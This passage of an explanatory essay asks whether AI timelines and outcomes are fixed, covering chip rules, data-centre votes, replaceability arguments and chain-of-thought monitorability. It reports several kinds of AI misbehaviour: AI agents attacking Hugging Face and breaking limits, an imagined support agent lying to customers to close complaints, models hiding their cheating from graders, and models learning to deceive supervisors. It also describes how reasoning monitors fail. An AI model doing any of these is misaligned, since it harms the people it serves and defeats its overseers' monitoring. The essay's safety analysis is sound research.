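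The rule is too new to have a measurable effect. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would fall about six months further behind for every year the rule lasted. The rule might barely slow progress at the frontier, because the leading companies are American.

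American voters could affect those companies more directly. On 3 November 2026 they voted against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

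These votes have not yet measurably affected the frontier either, since a developer can often build somewhere else. By the delay formula, losing a tenth of its compute would set a company back about two weeks. If opposition spread and slowed the growth of compute from 4.1 to 3.5 times a year, progress would fall about three weeks further behind for each year the slowdown lasted. To set a company back a year all at once, votes would have to take away more than 90% of its compute.

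## Whether a fixed arrival date would fix the outcome

Even if no law, vote or agreement could change when advanced AI arrives, the outcome could still depend on who builds it and how.

### The replaceability argument

Barnett and colleagues make a bold version of the argument. They think AI that can do whole jobs without people is certain to come, so a company can only hasten it or "wait for others to initiate it in our absence". Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

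1. Somebody will build AI that fully replaces human workers, whatever any one company does.
2. If one company holds back, others will build much the same thing in much the same way, with much the same results.
3. The results will be good overall, because full automation will bring material abundance and medical cures.
4. Companies should therefore build it as soon as they can.

Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize.

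The first two premises do not support the conclusion without the third. Someone who expects full automation to do harm could accept both and still think a delay of a few months is worthwhile. Replaceability also limits how far a company can bring the benefits forward. If its rivals are two months behind, the limit is two months.

The second premise fails if builders differ in care, aims or methods. Multiple discovery is evidence that different people find the same method, but they may not test it equally well or use it for the same purpose. For example, two companies might be on course to reach a dangerous capability in the same month, a careful one with a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a careless one with a 10% chance. If the careful company drops out, the date stays the same, but the risk is 10% rather than the 5% it would have been if the careful company had got there first.

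Companies can also use this reasoning to justify joining a race, and every company has a motive to believe that it is more careful than its rivals. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that OpenAI sought far more compute after about 2017 because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of advanced AI. In the example, a careful company that enters the race and wins half the time cuts the average risk from 10% to 7.5%. But if the extra competition makes both companies cut corners and raises each one's risk by half, the average becomes 11.25%, and the careful company should have stayed out.

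The third premise is doubtful too. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI start-up Workshop Labs, quotes Barnett's earlier estimate that the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize expects most people to live well anyway, on investments, government support and charity, and cites Qatar as an encouraging example. Drago answers that in most countries that live off oil or gas, the rulers profit and the public does not. If the same kind of wealth can lead to such different results, the outcome of full automation depends on politics as well as technology.

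### Changing the order of technologies

Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones but denies that this fixes their order. As he puts it, "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." People who foresee a harmful technology can speed up work on a remedy or a safer substitute, an approach known as differential technological development. Even if they cannot stop the harmful technology, they can be better prepared when it arrives.

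Drago's main example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar power when it cost far more than coal power, and manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply. The price of panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time total production has doubled, so ten doublings cut it by about 89%. Subsidies made those doublings happen sooner. Drago says renewables now produce close to half of all electricity. The worldwide share is nearer a third, but that is still far more than they would have reached without support.

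The Moon landings are another of his examples. The US government paid for technology that had no ordinary market, and was an early customer for makers of integrated circuits. Nobody has landed on the Moon since 1972, so commercial demand alone would probably have taken many more decades to get people there. Barnett and colleagues could reply that they expect attempts at control to fail when a technology brings an overwhelming economic or military advantage, and that landing on the Moon did not bring one.

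Drago also cites OpenAI, which began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. He thinks choices like this brought general intelligence decades closer. That estimate seems too high, given that OpenAI's bet on GPT-3 probably saved one or two years. OpenAI's founding is also an awkward example for him, because it sped up the technology he worries about.

For AI, Drago wants tools that help workers do their jobs to come before systems that replace workers. He suggests models that each serve one person, cheap models that small groups can run themselves, and narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He thinks the order matters because once people lose their wages, they can no longer pay for tools that keep them employable. He admits he cannot guarantee the plan will work.

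AI that assists workers may be hard to separate from AI that replaces them. A coding assistant becomes a replacement for a programmer once it makes few enough mistakes, so improving the assistant also brings the replacement closer. Drago wrote when people could still dismiss AI agents as unreliable, but by September 2026 Pachocki was describing models that carry out research projects.

Some safety methods also can't be developed before the AI capabilities they depend on. Pachocki points out that progress on safety has been closely tied to general progress in AI. For example, developers could not monitor a model's written reasoning until they had models that reasoned in writing. Computer security offers a better chance to change the order. Pachocki sees a narrow window in which defenders can use the best models to protect critical systems. Getting those models a few months before attackers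 do would help defenders even if the arrival date of advanced AI were fixed.

### A history without the worriers

David Manheim has imagined a history of AI in which hardly anyone worried about its dangers. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky never talks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, or Sam Altman, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Manheim was responding to people who blame Yudkowsky and his allies for starting the AI race by inspiring the founders of these companies.

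AlexNet and the transformer still appear in this alternative history, and the transformer catches on because it is easy to train in parallel. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the AI work. But nobody argues for making models much larger, so companies buy chips and build data centres years later than they did in reality. Language models spread through offices in 2025 as dull software for help desks and purchasing departments. By the time companies discover how well scaling works, much better hardware is available. By 2027 they have mostly caught up with the progress described in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which real-world AI advances very quickly.

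The biggest difference is how people treat the systems. Companies see little reason to pay for training on human preferences, and sellers promise "variance control" instead of safety. In one episode, a telephone company scores its customer-service agent on how many complaints it closes per minute. The agent learns to close them by telling customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologises. Sellers add monitoring dashboards after such incidents, but nobody considers a pause. By the time safety seems urgent, AI agents are already making decisions throughout finance and logistics.

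If this history is plausible, advanced AI could have arrived at about the same time with a much worse outcome. Manheim says that none of it is evidence, and offers it as a caution against the equally fictional idea that the world would have had more time to solve safety problems without the people who raised them.

The catching up is the least convincing part of Manheim's alternative history, in which training a model the size of GPT-4 eventually costs a few million dollars instead of a hundred million or more. If computation gets 1.3 times cheaper each year, four years of waiting cuts the cost only about threefold. The rest of the saving has to come from better methods, which a smaller field would probably find more slowly, or from unusually cheap chips. Manheim does give a reason for chips to be plentiful, which is that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing the most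 advanced chips, licenses its technology to other firms during the pandemic. But that licensing has little to do with the people he removed from history, and without it advanced AI might arrive years later.

Someone else would probably have worried too. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue the wrong purpose. If inventions have several independent discoverers, warnings probably do too. But a warning ten years later might have come after companies had settled into their habits.

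### Why the form of AI matters for safety

Two systems with the same abilities can be very different to supervise. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it produces the next token. To solve a hard problem, it writes down intermediate results, called its chain of thought, and reads them back as it continues. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) explains that the chain of thought is mostly in ordinary language because the model learned from human text. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, considers this fortunate.

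Supervisors can therefore look for signs of a bad plan before the model carries it out. The notes are not a complete record of what happens inside the model, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading them was one of the only ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*).

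AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned from wins and losses, so its engineers could study its moves and internal numbers but had no written explanation to read. If developers had built a general system this way, they would have had to infer its plans mostly from its behaviour.

They would also have had fewer ways to give it good values. Pachocki describes two main methods. In the first, developers reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, which works well on average but may fail in situations that training did not cover. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents respected a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits. The second method uses what a model learned from human text, for example by steering it towards the well-behaved characters it has read about. A system that learned entirely by trial and error would not have read about any such characters.

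Training on human text also has dangers, because a model learns from it how people lie and how developers test AI systems. Pachocki warns that a model with apparently good values can learn to twist them if developers then train it hard enough to achieve difficult goals. A system that had only ever played Go would not have learned that it had supervisors to deceive. A general system trained by trial and error might learn this, though, and it would not leave notes that its supervisors could read.

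### Whether readable reasoning will last

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described readable reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, so they would find it hard to hide a plan there. By September, however, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

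OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs: how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Both are imperfect measures of whether supervisors can catch bad behaviour. The table combines these results with other evidence on what makes monitoring harder.

| Cause | Effect | Can a developer avoid it? |
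|---|---|---|
| Lower pretraining loss | The model can do more without written reasoning | Only by giving up some capability |
| Designs that repeat some layers | The model does more work between tokens | Yes, but the model is less efficient |
| Reinforcement learning and text written by models | The model may gain more control over what it writes | Partly |
| Grading the written reasoning | The model learns to leave out whatever lowers its score | Mostly |

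The first cause is the best evidence that readability will decline no matter who builds advanced AI. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds a strong correlation between a model's pretraining loss and what it can later do without written reasoning. The limit on loss that Pachocki has proposed would therefore slow this decline. But Kaplan expects that companies would respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which might make their models better at controlling what they write.

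Developers can choose to build a looped transformer, in which a group of layers processes its own output several times before the model writes a token. The intermediate results, which researchers call neuralese, are lists of numbers that people can't read. OpenAI reportedly used this design in part of Astra. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

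Kahn reports that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power. If that were true of training compute, the design would make training two to ten times more efficient, and a company that gave it up would fall 3 to 11 months behind under the delay formula. That is a large disadvantage for one company to accept alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further with such designs, "others might". Barnett and colleagues reason the same way, but Kokotajlo concluded that the industry needs a common standard. If every company followed it, none would fall behind the others by keeping its models readable.

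Grading the reasoning is easier to avoid. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's analysis of a small training run in which the grading put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs that the model was cheating rose by 26%, while words related to cheating became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough, though. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that the same network writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so training on one can affect the other.

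Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

I(R; O) = H(O) − H(O | R)

If an output is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, there is one bit of uncertainty about it. If reading the reasoning always makes one of the two 90% likely, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provides 0.53 bits of information. The extra training improved monitoring in all three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it also helped in models without this problem. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a frontier model that can do hard tasks with little written reasoning.

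Models' reasoning therefore seems to become somewhat harder to read as they grow more capable, but developers' choices can speed up or slow down this change. Two companies could reach the same capability in the same month and still differ in how much of their models' reasoning anyone can check.

### Trade across quantum branches

A more speculative debate also depends on whether the outcome is already fixed. On one interpretation of quantum physics, chance events split the world into branches. David Matolcsi argues in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) that people in some branches could protect those in others from a hostile AI. In branches where humanity aligns its AI with human values, people could simulate AI takeovers and give ten planets to each simulated AI that spares Earth. A real AI, unsure whether it was in a simulation, would then have a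 reason to spare Earth too.

Nate Soares, who wrote the sceptical *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, replied that success or failure is probably already settled by facts common to all recent branches. A 20% chance of success would then reflect people's ignorance, not the share of branches that succeed. If success needed 75 lucky quantum coin flips, it would happen in only about one branch in 4×10²², and the survivors would not have enough stars to give one for each branch that failed.

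Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt replied that chance matters more than this, because it affects who falls ill and even who is born. Soares agreed that branches that split decades ago could differ far more, but he thought the survivors in those branches would have too many other doomed populations to save.
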